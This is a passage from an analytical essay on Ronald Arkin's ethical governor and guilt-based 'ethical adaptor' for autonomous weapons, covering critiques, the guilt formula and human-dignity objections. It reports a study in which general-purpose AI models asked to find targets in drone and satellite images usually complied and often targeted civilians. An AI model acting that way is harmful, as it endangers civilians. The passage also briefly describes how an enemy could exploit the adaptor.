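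Recognising people who are *hors de combat* is harder. Sparrow allows that a robot might learn to recognise a white flag, or that armies might agree to carry electronic "surrender beacons". But an unconscious soldier, separated from his comrades, can look to a computer like a soldier lying in ambush. A warship that has lost its guns may have the same radar profile as one that can still fight. People often work out such cases from context and from what they expect others to do. The governor's instruction to take wounded enemies prisoner is only useful if some other part of the machine can recognise that they are wounded.

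Computer vision has improved greatly since Arkin's tests, but his condition does not seem to have been met. In March 2026, Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* described the Bumblebee, an advanced drone in use in Ukraine. Once a person selects the target, the drone can complete the attack alone. Such drones are still less accurate than skilled humans. Transformer also quoted a New York Times report that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue many kinds of target without human help "have yet to appear".

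### Whether ethics can be a list of rules

Even if a weapon had perfect vision, Sparrow would object that its governor presumes "an impoverished account of ethics", in which ethics consists of clear rules with a clear ranking for cases where they conflict. He thinks philosophers' theories are only sketches of people's moral intuitions, which are far more complicated and depend heavily on context. Even applying these theories takes judgement. A consequentialist, for example, has to decide how far into the future to trace the effects of an act.

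His main example is murder. Killing someone intentionally is murder, unless it happens between combatants in a declared war, in self-defence, or on the orders of a state after a fair trial. To sort killings correctly, a machine would have to apply ideas such as intention, legitimacy and justice. Sparrow argues that even a rule that sorted every case correctly would not capture why murder is a great evil, because that depends on murder's place in a wider network of moral and emotional responses. He concludes that a machine could behave ethically only by becoming a full moral agent.

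Arkin's answer to part of this is that the governor deals with law, which states have already written down. Arkin and colleagues use fairly simple logic because the laws of war and rules of engagement are relatively clear about what they require and forbid. They concede that a robot in healthcare, or in a close relationship with a person, would need a logic suited to deeper reasoning. On this view, a weapon has to follow rules such as staying away from hospitals, but it does not have to understand why murder is evil.

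This is a good answer for hospitals and cemeteries, since a map can settle most cases. It is much weaker for proportionality. The law forbids excessive harm but doesn't specify how much harm each level of necessity permits. Arkin's team used a table of these limits, with values it made up for the demonstration. For a real weapon, somebody would have to fill in the table and rate the targets before the mission, and that person would be making the judgement that Noel Sharkey called the hard proportionality problem. Heyns would add that they would be making it in the abstract, before anyone knew who was in the taxi.

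Arkin has also suggested letting an operator follow the robot's ethical reasoning and step in when it is about to go wrong. Sparrow replies that this would sacrifice the speed and the independence from radio links that make autonomous weapons attractive to armies. Having the robot call the operator only for difficult cases would not help much, because recognising a difficult case takes as much moral judgement as resolving it.

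Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), who also build machine ethics on logic, propose in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* software that would lock a gun when firing it would be wrong. They could limit the software to the law, but they want it to act ethically even where local laws depart wildly from standard Western moral theories. In their first simulation, the program proves in less than a second that it must lock an attacker's rifle. The proof relies on a principle that forbids depriving an innocent person of the ability to pursue any of their goals.

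This is closer to what the critics want than the cemetery rule, because the potential victim appears in the reason for not shooting. But the principle protects innocent people, and the dignity objection also covers soldiers who may lawfully be killed. In the second simulation, the program lets a police officer shoot the attacker. It relies on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an unintended harm for the sake of a good end. Bringsjord and colleagues add the condition that the agent would rather the situation were different and the act unnecessary. A soldier who meets this condition has something like regret. The researchers leave the condition out of their present work because it requires reasoning about how things might have been, which is very hard to compute.

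### A limit from mathematical logic

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no computer could always find the right action, even if it had all the facts. They start from the halting problem. If a program could predict whether any given program would eventually stop, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program. Given another program's code, the contrary program predicts whether that program would stop when run on its own code. It then loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "never stops". When run on its own code, the contrary program stops if and only if it does not stop. This is impossible, so the predictor cannot exist.

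For similar reasons, no program can always tell whether another program will ever execute a particular instruction. Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral dilemma. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, with its complete code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any input would make it send a train into a group of workers. The code determines the right answer, but no robot can find it in every such case. In their military version, drones inspect the autopilots of road convoys for sabotage and must use deadly force only against those with malicious code.

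The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on the governor, which compares a finite list of rules with a finite list of facts and so always finishes. The theorem shows that no machine can always choose rightly, but Arkin never claimed that one could. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may be rare and artificial, and leave open whether a human guard would do better.

Their practical advice is more useful. They want manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that a weapon's software meets its specification. Such a proof might show that a governor never releases an attack while a coded prohibition applies, but not that the evidence is accurate or the rules are right. The three computer scientists also fear that governments might misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error.

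### What became of the programme

Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. He told Communications of the ACM that the amount might reflect the department's enthusiasm for the subject. He said that "you get little or no feedback" after handing in such a project, and that he did not know whether the department would ever use the design.

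He has continued to oppose an outright ban. Georgia Tech's *killer robots* page lists a news item in which he discusses why a ban on warfighting robots is premature. But he has also supported what he calls a "quasi-moratorium", under which nobody would develop certain classes of these weapons for at least ten years, with a review after five. This position is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest, and it fits his view that the hypothesis needs long research by many people.

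Academic roboticists continued to develop the idea of a governor. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line from Arkin's design to "consequence engines", which simulate possible actions and filter out those with bad results, and to systems that combine machine learning with logical rules. It proposes a successor that judges a machine's behaviour over time instead of one action at a time.

Military programmes have mostly turned to measuring machines and training people. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, announced seven contracts to explore ways to assess whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. The programme, ASIMOV, aims to build benchmarks that rate how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a system is for it. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, says the programme runs for 24 months and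 likens the benchmarks to the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. Such benchmarks could keep an unready weapon out of service, but they would not stop a deployed weapon from firing a particular shot.

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, have tried software that scores the ethics of tactical decisions about using autonomous weapons, according to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The software scores the commander, not the weapon, and is meant to help commanders exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force that US policy has required. Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January 2026 Pentagon memo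 had apparently dropped that requirement.

Training commanders has a limit because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, a military system may act while out of contact and faster than a commander can intervene. In those conditions, a check during the attack has to be inside the weapon, as Arkin proposed. General-purpose AI models do not appear to have such a check. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked such models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Adding a governor to such a model would not be enough if the governor also relied on the model to identify civilians.

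## Guilt, compassion and dignity written as software

A weapon with an ethical governor will still sometimes kill people it should have spared, when its evidence or rules are wrong. Arkin and Ulam designed the ethical adaptor to limit the damage after such a mistake. It keeps a running number, which they call guilt, and disarms the robot step by step as the number grows. Arkin and colleagues explain that the word does not imply that the robot feels guilt as a human might.

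They chose guilt for its effect on people's behaviour. People who feel ashamed think badly of themselves, while those who feel guilty think badly of a particular act and may resolve to do better. The choice was also practical, because they found a mathematical model of guilt that they could adapt but few usable models of compassion.

Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports an online survey his team completed in 2007. Roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and members of the public considered, among other things, which emotions might benefit a military robot. Fifty-nine per cent thought sympathy would be beneficial and 49 per cent thought guilt would, though the team built guilt and not sympathy. Seventy-five per cent opposed anger. The sample was far from representative. Only 11 per cent of respondents were women, and the typical respondent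 was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology and robots.

### A formula from a study of students

The psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck published the model in 2003. They gave 270 high school students descriptions of ten situations and asked whether they would feel guilty in each. They also asked whether the students would feel that they had violated a norm, would keep worrying about what they had done, and would want to put it right. The answers to these three questions predicted the answers about guilt. Worrying was the strongest predictor and violating a norm was the weakest.

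The model gives the probability P that a person feels guilty in a situation:

logit(P) = a(β − θ)

Here β is the power of the situation to make people feel guilty, θ is the person's own threshold, and a is a weight for the situation. The logit of P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when P is one half. A person whose threshold exactly equals the power of the situation is therefore as likely as not to feel guilty, and a person with a higher threshold needs a worse situation. β is itself a weighted sum of components, each with a weight σ, plus an adjustment τ:

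β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + … + τ

Arkin and colleagues drop the logit and keep the rest:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

The formula now gives an amount of guilt instead of a probability. Its components were the students' reactions to an act, such as worrying about it, but for the robot they are counts of casualties and damage. The adaptor therefore takes the form of its sum from psychology, but the study of students does not support the choice of what the robot adds up.

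The software version of guilt also leaves out the wish to make amends. A robot whose guilt value has reached the maximum stops shooting, but it does not go back to help the people it injured.

### How guilt builds up and disarms the robot

After every attack, the robot estimates the harm it has done, using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. The adaptor compares this with the estimate that the governor made before the attack. If d is the actual damage of some type, d̂ the estimated damage and t a tolerance set by the designers, guilt rises whenever

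d − d̂ > t

If the tolerance for noncombatant casualties is zero, a single unexpected one raises the robot's guilt. People can also raise it by criticising what the robot did, and the adjustment τ comes from such input by the operator.

To work out how much guilt to add, the adaptor uses four components:

1. the number of friendly casualties;
2. the number of noncombatant casualties;
3. the noncombatant casualties beyond those that the target's military necessity allows;
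4. the damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows.

The designers give each component a weight between zero and infinity, and each robot a threshold θ at the start of the mission. The factor a depends on the military necessity of the whole mission. In the team's tests it was 1 for a mission of low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same harm produced less guilt on a more important mission.

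The adaptor adds each new amount of guilt to a total that can only rise during a mission. Designers group the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and give each class a guilt threshold at which the adaptor disables it. The most destructive class has the lowest threshold, so the robot loses those weapons first. When guilt reaches the maximum, the adaptor disables all weapons, and the robot may not fire again until people have reviewed its conduct after the mission. It can stay in the field as a scout.

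The robot cannot lift the restriction that its guilt triggers, but an operator can override it by explicitly taking responsibility and accepting an outside review. Because the adaptor has just interrupted the operators' own mission, how well the restriction works depends heavily on how seriously they take that review.

### The published case

Arkin and colleagues demonstrate the adaptor in a simulation. An unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones, with orders to attack any enemy combatants it identifies there. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in its own weapon class. The mission has medium military necessity, so *a* is 0.75, and the maximum guilt is 100.

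In the first zone, the helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians will die and no building will suffer excessive damage. Ground forces then find that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the helicopter detects that the blast badly damaged a nearby civilian building. The adaptor scores the attack as follows.

| Component | Weight | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
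| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Excess noncombatant casualties | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Excess structural damage | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The contributions add up to 77, and the factor for medium necessity reduces this:

Guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This is above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. In the second zone the helicopter has to use its Hellfire missiles, and it again kills more noncombatants than it had estimated. Its guilt reaches 100 and it loses all its weapons.

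The printed calculation includes the term 0 × ∞ for friendly casualties, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, though the team plainly means it to be zero. It also omits θ, as if the helicopter's threshold were zero. With a threshold of 20, the same attack would produce only 42.75 points of guilt.

The third component is more puzzling because Arkin and colleagues define it as a number of casualties but enter 1 for an attack that unexpectedly killed two people. The 1 represents one step on a scale of severity, from the robot's prediction of no harm to the low level of harm the attack did. If they had counted people, this term would have been 100 and the total guilt 95.25. Because they counted steps, a third bystander's death would, oddly, have raised guilt by only three quarters of a point, to 58.5, if the software had still classed the harm as low.

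Arkin and colleagues stress that the numbers are arbitrary placeholders for a proof of concept. They suggest that designers could find real values through simulation, or with a learning method that nobody has yet developed. It would be unfair to criticize them for the figure of 57.75. The choice of what to add up deserves more scrutiny, because new weights would not change it.

### What the number measures

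Suppose the helicopter had dropped the same bomb, killed the same two people and damaged the same building, but on a mission of high military necessity. The factor a would be 0.5 and guilt would be 38.5. If the threshold for the bombs were 50, for example, the helicopter would keep them, even though the deaths and the robot's error would be just as serious.

Military necessity counts twice. An important target allows more harm before any of it counts as excessive, and an important mission then reduces the guilt assigned for the excess. This makes sense for deciding when disarming the robot is worth the setback to the mission, but less sense as a measure of how badly the robot acted.

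Now suppose that, on a mission of medium necessity, the governor foresees twenty civilian deaths, permits the attack, and exactly twenty civilians die. No harm exceeds what the governor allowed, so only the second component contributes:

Guilt = 0.75 × (20 × 1) = 15

Even 15 may be too high. Under the trigger rule, guilt rises only when the harm exceeds the estimate. Here it does not, so the adaptor might add nothing, which does not fit well with the formula. Either way, twenty expected deaths produce far less guilt than two unexpected deaths and a damaged building. The robot would have to kill 77 civilians as planned to produce as much guilt as in the published case.

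| What the attack does | Mission necessity | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Two unexpected civilian deaths and a damaged building | Low | 77 |
| The same | Medium | 57.75 |
| The same | High | 38.5 |
| Twenty foreseen and permitted civilian deaths | Medium | 15, or 0 under the trigger rule |
| Any number of enemy combatants killed, with no other harm | Any | 0 |
| One unexpected friendly casualty | Any | Maximum |

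Guilt therefore depends more on the robot's miscalculation than on the number of people killed. This makes sense as engineering, because a robot whose forecasts turn out wrong may be wrong again, and it is sensible to take away its largest weapons until someone finds the fault. The adaptor works rather like a fuse, limiting further damage without identifying the cause.

Arkin and colleagues' model of guilt is narrower than the principle behind it. They want guilt to arise only from unintended effects, but under the doctrine of double effect, which they cite, bystanders' deaths that a commander foresees but does not aim at are also unintended. An officer who approved an attack knowing that it would kill twenty civilians might think he was justified and still feel terrible about their deaths for years. After the same attack, the robot would go on to its next target with all or nearly all of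 its weapons available.

### The soldier who adds nothing

The formula leaves out the people the weapon targets, unless the robot has already recognised them as surrendered or wounded. The death of the sergeant whom an autonomous aircraft killed beside his ammunition depot would leave the guilt variable at zero, because he was neither a friendly casualty nor a noncombatant and no building collapsed. In the published case, the damaged building adds 18.75 points, but the enemy soldiers killed by the bomb add nothing, however many there were.

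Arkin's team could reply that guilt would be out of place here. Following Haidt, they hold that guilt comes from breaking moral rules, and a lawful attack on a soldier breaks none of the machine's rules. This reasonably explains why the design ignores the sergeant. But the dignity objection is largely about him, and it applies even when an attack goes exactly as planned, while the adaptor responds only when something has gone wrong.

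An engineer could add a fifth component for enemy dead, but the adaptor would then gradually disarm the robot for carrying out its orders. The change also might not answer the critics, because they object to how the machine decides to kill the sergeant, and a penalty afterwards would not change how it decided.

### Guilt after the harm

Another criticism, from LaGrandeur (2015) in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, is that software like the adaptor, which is supposed to protect people, starts to work only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. He grants that guilt works this way in people too.

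He is right about the adaptor. Guilt is zero at the start of a mission, so the first attack goes ahead exactly as it would without the adaptor. Human guilt also works in advance, because people avoid doing things they expect to feel guilty about. Arkin's robot does not anticipate guilt, so it relies on the governor to hold it back beforehand. If the governor makes a mistake, somebody dies before the adaptor does anything.

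Arkin and colleagues answer that "being willing and able to throw down one's arms" after unforeseen events is better than having no such mechanism. This is true, but having no mechanism is a weak baseline. In their demonstration, the adaptor does not prevent the second set of civilian deaths, although a bomb might have killed more people than the missile did. An army could instead ground any weapon after its first unexpected civilian death, which would have prevented the second strike without a model of guilt. The adaptor's advantage is that it lets the robot keep fighting with smaller weapons, which matters more to the commander than to the people living in the second kill zone.

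The adaptor also depends on reports of what happened. In the demonstration, friendly troops nearby discovered the two dead. A drone far behind enemy lines might receive no such report, and its guilt value would then stay at zero, as though its estimate had been correct.

LaGrandeur also doubts that a robot could learn much from its guilt. Few battlefield situations are identical, he writes, and he asks how many atrocities one robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to avoid the next. His objection applies to a part of the design that Arkin and colleagues had planned but not implemented, a review after each mission that might turn the causes of the robot's guilt into new prohibitions for the governor. The working part of the adaptor does not learn in this way. It switches off the bombs whatever the next target looks like, which is crude but does not require the robot to recognise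 that two situations are alike. The adaptor also measures guilt by degree, so LaGrandeur's complaint that Arkin reduces guilt to true or false does not fit it.

### Compassion through obedience

Compassion is the emotion Human Rights Watch and Heyns most want from whoever decides to kill. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet put it directly into the robot and that some people may consider this a serious deficit. But they argue that a robot exhibits compassion if it strictly obeys the laws of war and its rules of engagement, because the law already contains a good deal of it. They list civilians, the wounded and other noncombatants, civilian property and the environment as beneficiaries.

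This idea has some merit. States presumably forbade attacks on the wounded partly because people pitied them. A robot that follows the rule protects a wounded man just as pity would have, and the reason he was spared may not matter much to him.

Even so, the compassion in this argument belongs to the people who made the law. A guard who leaves his prisoners unharmed only because he fears a court martial also keeps the law, but few people would call him compassionate. The list suggests that Arkin and colleagues use the word loosely, since an army can protect a bridge from damage, but it is hard to see how anyone could feel compassion for one.

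Their list omits the enemy soldier who can still fight, for whom this matters most. A robot that only obeys the law would not show mercy the law does not require, as Stigler did when he let the crippled bomber go. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, so a commander could order the robot to spare, for example, soldiers who are running away. The mercy would then be the commander's, shown in advance to a category of people.

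Arkin and colleagues do not seem entirely satisfied with their argument, since they hope to extend the adaptor to reflect compassion more directly. To spare a lawful target, they would need a variable that could stop an attack the governor permits. Writing one might not be very hard, but an army would have to want a weapon that sometimes declined a lawful order. In the 2007 survey, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical, but a robot that refuses on those grounds is easier to accept than one that refuses out of pity for the enemy.

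### Dignity for patients

Arkin and colleagues also set out a plan for research on dignity, but it covers home robots and robots that look after people, including children, the elderly and those wounded in war, rather than weapons. Drawing on work on elderly care, they identify four aspects of dignity that such a robot should protect: people's autonomy, their privacy, their freedom from strong or continued pain, and their self-respect and sense of identity.

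A person can lose some forms of dignity, such as self-respect, little by little. A robot nurse might damage an old man's self-respect by talking to him as if he were a child. Critics of autonomous weapons mostly mean the inviolable dignity that nobody can lose. Arkin's weapons would have rules and a guilt variable, and the work on dignity was for other machines. It is therefore an overstatement to say that he proposed to build regard for dignity into weapons.

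Under the plan, researchers would add emotions such as empathy and gratitude to the adaptor, and a model of what the person in the robot's care is feeling. They would base the robot's ethical behaviour on biology and psychology. They would give the governor a deontic logic, which distinguishes what an agent may do from what it must do. They would also build an adviser that offers human carers a second opinion on difficult cases.

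From the start, Arkin had meant the software to have uses beyond weapons. The abstract of *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009), the paper that introduced the adaptor, mentions eldercare as another use. Arkin later told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the whole point of the architecture was to make it general.

Its next use was in the care of people with early Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, which is known as facial masking, so a patient who is happy and interested in the conversation may look cold or bored. *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* (Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, 2014) explains that family members and even health professionals misjudge such patients, and often ignore what they say about their feelings because their faces seem to contradict it. With money from the US National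 Science Foundation, the three researchers began a five-year project to develop a robot "co-mediator" to help others understand the patient.

The robot would get to know the patient at home and then assist at appointments. It might remind the doctor that a blank face may not mean indifference, or report that the patient had been in low spirits for weeks. It could also suggest better questions. Researchers had found that people with Parkinson's spoke more positively when asked what had been satisfying in the past week than when asked what had been difficult.

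For the robot's own emotional state, Arkin and colleagues reuse the guilt formula with one word changed:

Empathy = a(β − θ)

The factor a now depends on how necessary an empathic response is, and the robot would express the result through words, gestures and how close it stands to people. The same formula was thus used to model a helicopter's guilt over deaths and a care robot's empathy, which suggests that it contains little specific to either emotion. The variable resembles guilt or empathy because of what raises it and the behaviour that follows.

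The plan also shows how the aspects of dignity can conflict. A robot that tells a doctor what a patient said in a relaxed conversation at home may correct the doctor's false impression of him and so protect his self-respect, but it may also invade his privacy. Arkin and colleagues expected to eventually need studies with human subjects to validate their methods.

Arkin's *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators* describes a robot that watches for a mismatch between the emotional states that patient and caregiver perceive, and that includes the ethical architecture from the military project. In 2017, Jaeeun Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati published a version of the governor for this work. Shim's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* explains that the governor lets the robot intervene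 between the two people to protect the dignity of both.

The team tried this governor on a humanoid robot in simulated situations. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* reports that they then showed videos of the interventions to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot had responded appropriately. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers* reported that the team planned to make the robot sound less accusatory and to use physiological data to read people's emotions better. The article stressed that a robot cannot replace empathy between two people. The test provides some evidence of how the robot's behaviour looks to older onlookers, but less of how it feels to have a robot interrupt one's own quarrel. Because it tested intervention rules, it also provides little evidence about the empathy variable.

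A later project gave moral emotions a larger role. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) proposed a robot that works out what several ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, recommend. When the theories disagree, moral emotions help the robot choose which to follow. One test case was a game with a child, where the robot might lose on purpose if the child seemed upset. Another was teaching an older person to sort pills, where a small deception might reduce frustration but could make the training less safe. The researchers planned to compare the robot's choices with those of ordinary people and experts in ethics.

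In this design, the emotion comes before the act and affects the decision, whereas the guilt in the adaptor does not affect a first attack. The design is closer to what critics of autonomous weapons find lacking in machines. But Arkin and colleagues proposed it for games and pills. In a weapon, an emotional variable would determine whether a person's rights or the best overall outcome should come first, and a commander might well find that alarming.

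### Since 2020

Since 2020, nobody appears to have published a proposal to put moral emotions into a weapon. The lack of published proposals is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because military research need not be public and engineers may be doing something similar under a name that doesn't mention emotion.

Researchers have continued to work on moral emotions in other machines. *Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics* (2022) suggests that a machine able to represent other people's fear would hold back from harming them. This seems too hopeful, at least for a weapon. A machine could represent someone's fear without being moved by it, and an army could use a device that detects fear to find soldiers who are hiding.

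*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) studies guilt among agents that can either cooperate or take advantage of one another. Guilt can improve cooperation, but an agent should feel it only when its partners can express guilt too, because guilt-free partners will otherwise exploit it. Such partners are unlikely in war. The comparison is loose, since the adaptor's guilt is mainly about civilians rather than the enemy, but the adaptor could be exploited in a similar way. An enemy who knew how it worked could move civilians close to a target just before an attack. The attack would then kill more civilians than the robot had estimated, and the robot would lose the use of its weapons. The enemy would be committing a crime by doing this, however, and removing the adaptor would not protect the civilians.

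*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes to secure moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons through directives that people give in advance. It reports the view of several philosophers that only human agents and possibly sentient machines can be morally responsible. Responsibility usually requires free choice, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act as one intends. A guilt variable provides none of these, although an after-action review of why the variable rose might help establish what the commander knew.

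## The reply that dignity does not single out autonomous weapons

Arkin's team tried to supply some of what critics find missing from autonomous weapons, but other writers deny that anything important is missing. In their view, an enemy soldier is owed only treatment that complies with the law of war, and killing him with an autonomous weapon is no less respectful than killing him with the missiles and artillery that most critics accept. If they are right, an autonomous weapon needs something like the ethical governor but does not need guilt or compassion, except perhaps to limit errors.

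### What a violation of dignity requires

Sharkey calls the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher the main critic of appeals to dignity in this debate. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, observes that the word has served international politics well since 1948 because fierce adversaries can all endorse it while interpreting it differently. To make it more definite, he ties it to basic rights that belong to individuals. His tentative list, as Sharkey reports it, contains five:

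- not to be severely humiliated or made an object of public contempt;
- to have a minimum of freedom to act and decide;
- to receive support in severe need;
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering;
- not to be treated merely as a means to other people's ends, without consent and at the cost or risk of severe harm.

Birnbacher complains that people also use "against human dignity" for anything immoral, or simply to express disgust. The philosopher Maciej Zając concludes from this in *No Right To Mercy* (2020) that it makes no sense for someone to say that an attack violated his dignity but none of his rights.

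Birnbacher applies his test only to civilians. He says soldiers "are part of the game", know what war involves and may be able to opt out. But conscripts often cannot opt out. Zając, who agrees with most of Birnbacher's case, points out that an army can wrong enemy soldiers by pretending to surrender in order to kill them, or by using weapons that cause needless suffering.

The autonomous aircraft that killed the sergeant at his depot did not clearly violate any right on the list. It did not humiliate him, and the enemy killed him because he was a soldier, not to use him for something. His death ended his freedom, but it would also have done so if a sniper had killed him.

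The philosopher Patrick Lin suggests another candidate in *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015), which is a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely. Combatants may have this right even though they are liable to be killed at any time. Heyns holds that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary. Zając replies that a machine which reliably picks lawful targets must be responding to the facts that make them lawful, so its choices are not arbitrary. Zając uses "arbitrary" for a choice that ignores the relevant facts, whereas Heyns uses it for one that nobody has thought about.

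Critics of autonomous weapons could propose a new right to have a person decide whether one is killed. Birnbacher leaves room for this because he thinks the list of rights connected with dignity grows, often in response to new technology. But the critics would have to defend the right on its merits, because they cannot derive it from the word "dignity".

### Which kinds of dignity a machine could offend

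Sharkey wants a ban on autonomous weapons, so her doubts about the dignity objection are not a defence of them. Her survey of the meanings of dignity covers inviolable worth, rank and honourable conduct, as well as the respect that people show one another and the conditions for a decent life. Nora Jacobson interviewed people marginalised by poor health or low social status and found that contempt and exclusion could make them lose their confidence and sense of worth. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. Sharkey thinks autonomous weapons would damage at least four of them: living to a normal age, moving about freely, developing emotionally without being stunted by fear, and controlling one's surroundings.

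Whether these weapons offend against dignity, and whether they differ from other weapons in doing so, depends on which sense one has in mind.

| Sense of dignity | Could an accurate autonomous weapon offend it? | Is this peculiar to autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Inviolable worth | It could not remove it, but using the weapon might fail to honour it | Disputed |
| High rank shared by all human beings | Yes, if it is an affront to be killed by a lower kind of thing | No, animals and viruses also kill people |
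| Honourable conduct | No, this depends on how the person behaves | No |
| Self-respect and respect from others | Yes, for example by keeping a village under armed watch | No, piloted drones can do this |
| Conditions for a decent life | Yes, through death, injury and fear | No, most weapons do this |
| Dignity of humanity as a whole | Only if a species can have dignity | No, other machines also make decisions about people |

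The clearest offences against dignity are in the rows on self-respect and the conditions for a decent life. Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could frighten civilians so badly that it violates their dignity, because the weapons are unpredictable and usually only one side has them. But he thinks remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause the same fear.

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, makes the argument about rank in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. She argues that if being killed by a lower being violates dignity, then so does dying from a bacterial infection, a conclusion that seems wrong. She also asks why an artificially intelligent weapon must rank below human beings, and suspects that people assume their own superiority.

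Birnbacher denies that a species can have dignity. Even if it can, an argument based on that dignity would apply to much more than weapons. Sharkey notes that Heyns worries about machines taking over human decisions in general, including decisions that don't involve killing. This leaves inviolable worth as the only sense of dignity in which autonomous weapons might be a special case.

### The comparison with missiles, artillery and mines

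Suppose instead that the sergeant had died when guns twenty kilometres away shelled the depot, after an officer read its position off a map. The officer knew that guards were probably there but nothing about this one. Nobody considered the sergeant's life in particular, and he could not have appealed to the gunners' humanity, because they never saw him. Yet few critics of autonomous weapons would say that the shelling violated his dignity.

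The argument from such cases has three steps.

1. Artillery, cruise missiles and mines kill people whom nobody has considered individually.
2. If killing without that consideration violates dignity, these weapons violate it too.
3. Anyone who accepts these weapons must therefore drop the objection or identify a relevant difference.

Pop notes that long-distance missiles, drones and air strikes also destroy a person's ability to make choices, and she has found no satisfactory explanation of why autonomous weapons would be worse in this respect. In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* (2016), Saxton asks whether infantrymen mown down by machine guns in the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers whom autonomous machine guns might kill in future. Artillery, which he also mentions, supports the point better, because a machine-gunner, like the one in Nagel's example, can see the men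 he shoots.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller used examples of weapons that do some of the target selection. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, report that his 2023 article cited the Mark 46, a homing torpedo, and CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. He also cited reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding, without knowing who is there.

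### Condemning the older weapons too

A critic can accept the comparison and conclude that artillery also violates dignity. Sharkey describes two versions of this answer, that all war violates dignity and that any weapon does so if it causes extreme suffering or humiliation, as chemical and nuclear weapons do. A related idea appears in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), in which Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, political theorists who oppose autonomous weapons, link military AI to systematic killing, which they associate with some of the darkest episodes in history. They can therefore criticise older forms of systematic killing for the same reason.

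This answer is consistent, but if dignity rules out artillery, very little of modern war remains permissible, and a campaign for a treaty on one type of weapon becomes a campaign for something close to pacifism. If extreme suffering is what matters, the objection applies to the warhead and not to the software that aims it, and it does not cover the sergeant, who died instantly. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, an article in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, raises the question of whether precise weapons that kill at once might be an improvement on crude ones that left soldiers to die slowly, though a precise weapon with a human operator would have the same advantage.

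Most states have joined a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but campaigners against mines mainly objected that they maim civilians, often years after a war has ended. The ban therefore gives the critics only weak evidence that people think it wrong for a device to kill a soldier whom nobody has considered.

### A person chose the target or the place

A better answer is that in the accepted cases, someone chose what to attack. A planner picks the building that a cruise missile will hit, and an artillery officer picks the place and the time. They may not know who will die, but they know what they are attacking. The officer who sent the aircraft into the valley did not know where, when or whom it would strike.

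This is a real difference, but it is one of degree. The officer chose a valley, a period of some hours and a type of target. If he had sent the aircraft to one trench for five minutes, he would have known about as much as the artillery officer does. Reconnaissance by fire is also a hard case for this distinction, because soldiers who shoot into a wood to find out whether anyone is there know less about their targets than the programmer of a good autonomous weapon might.

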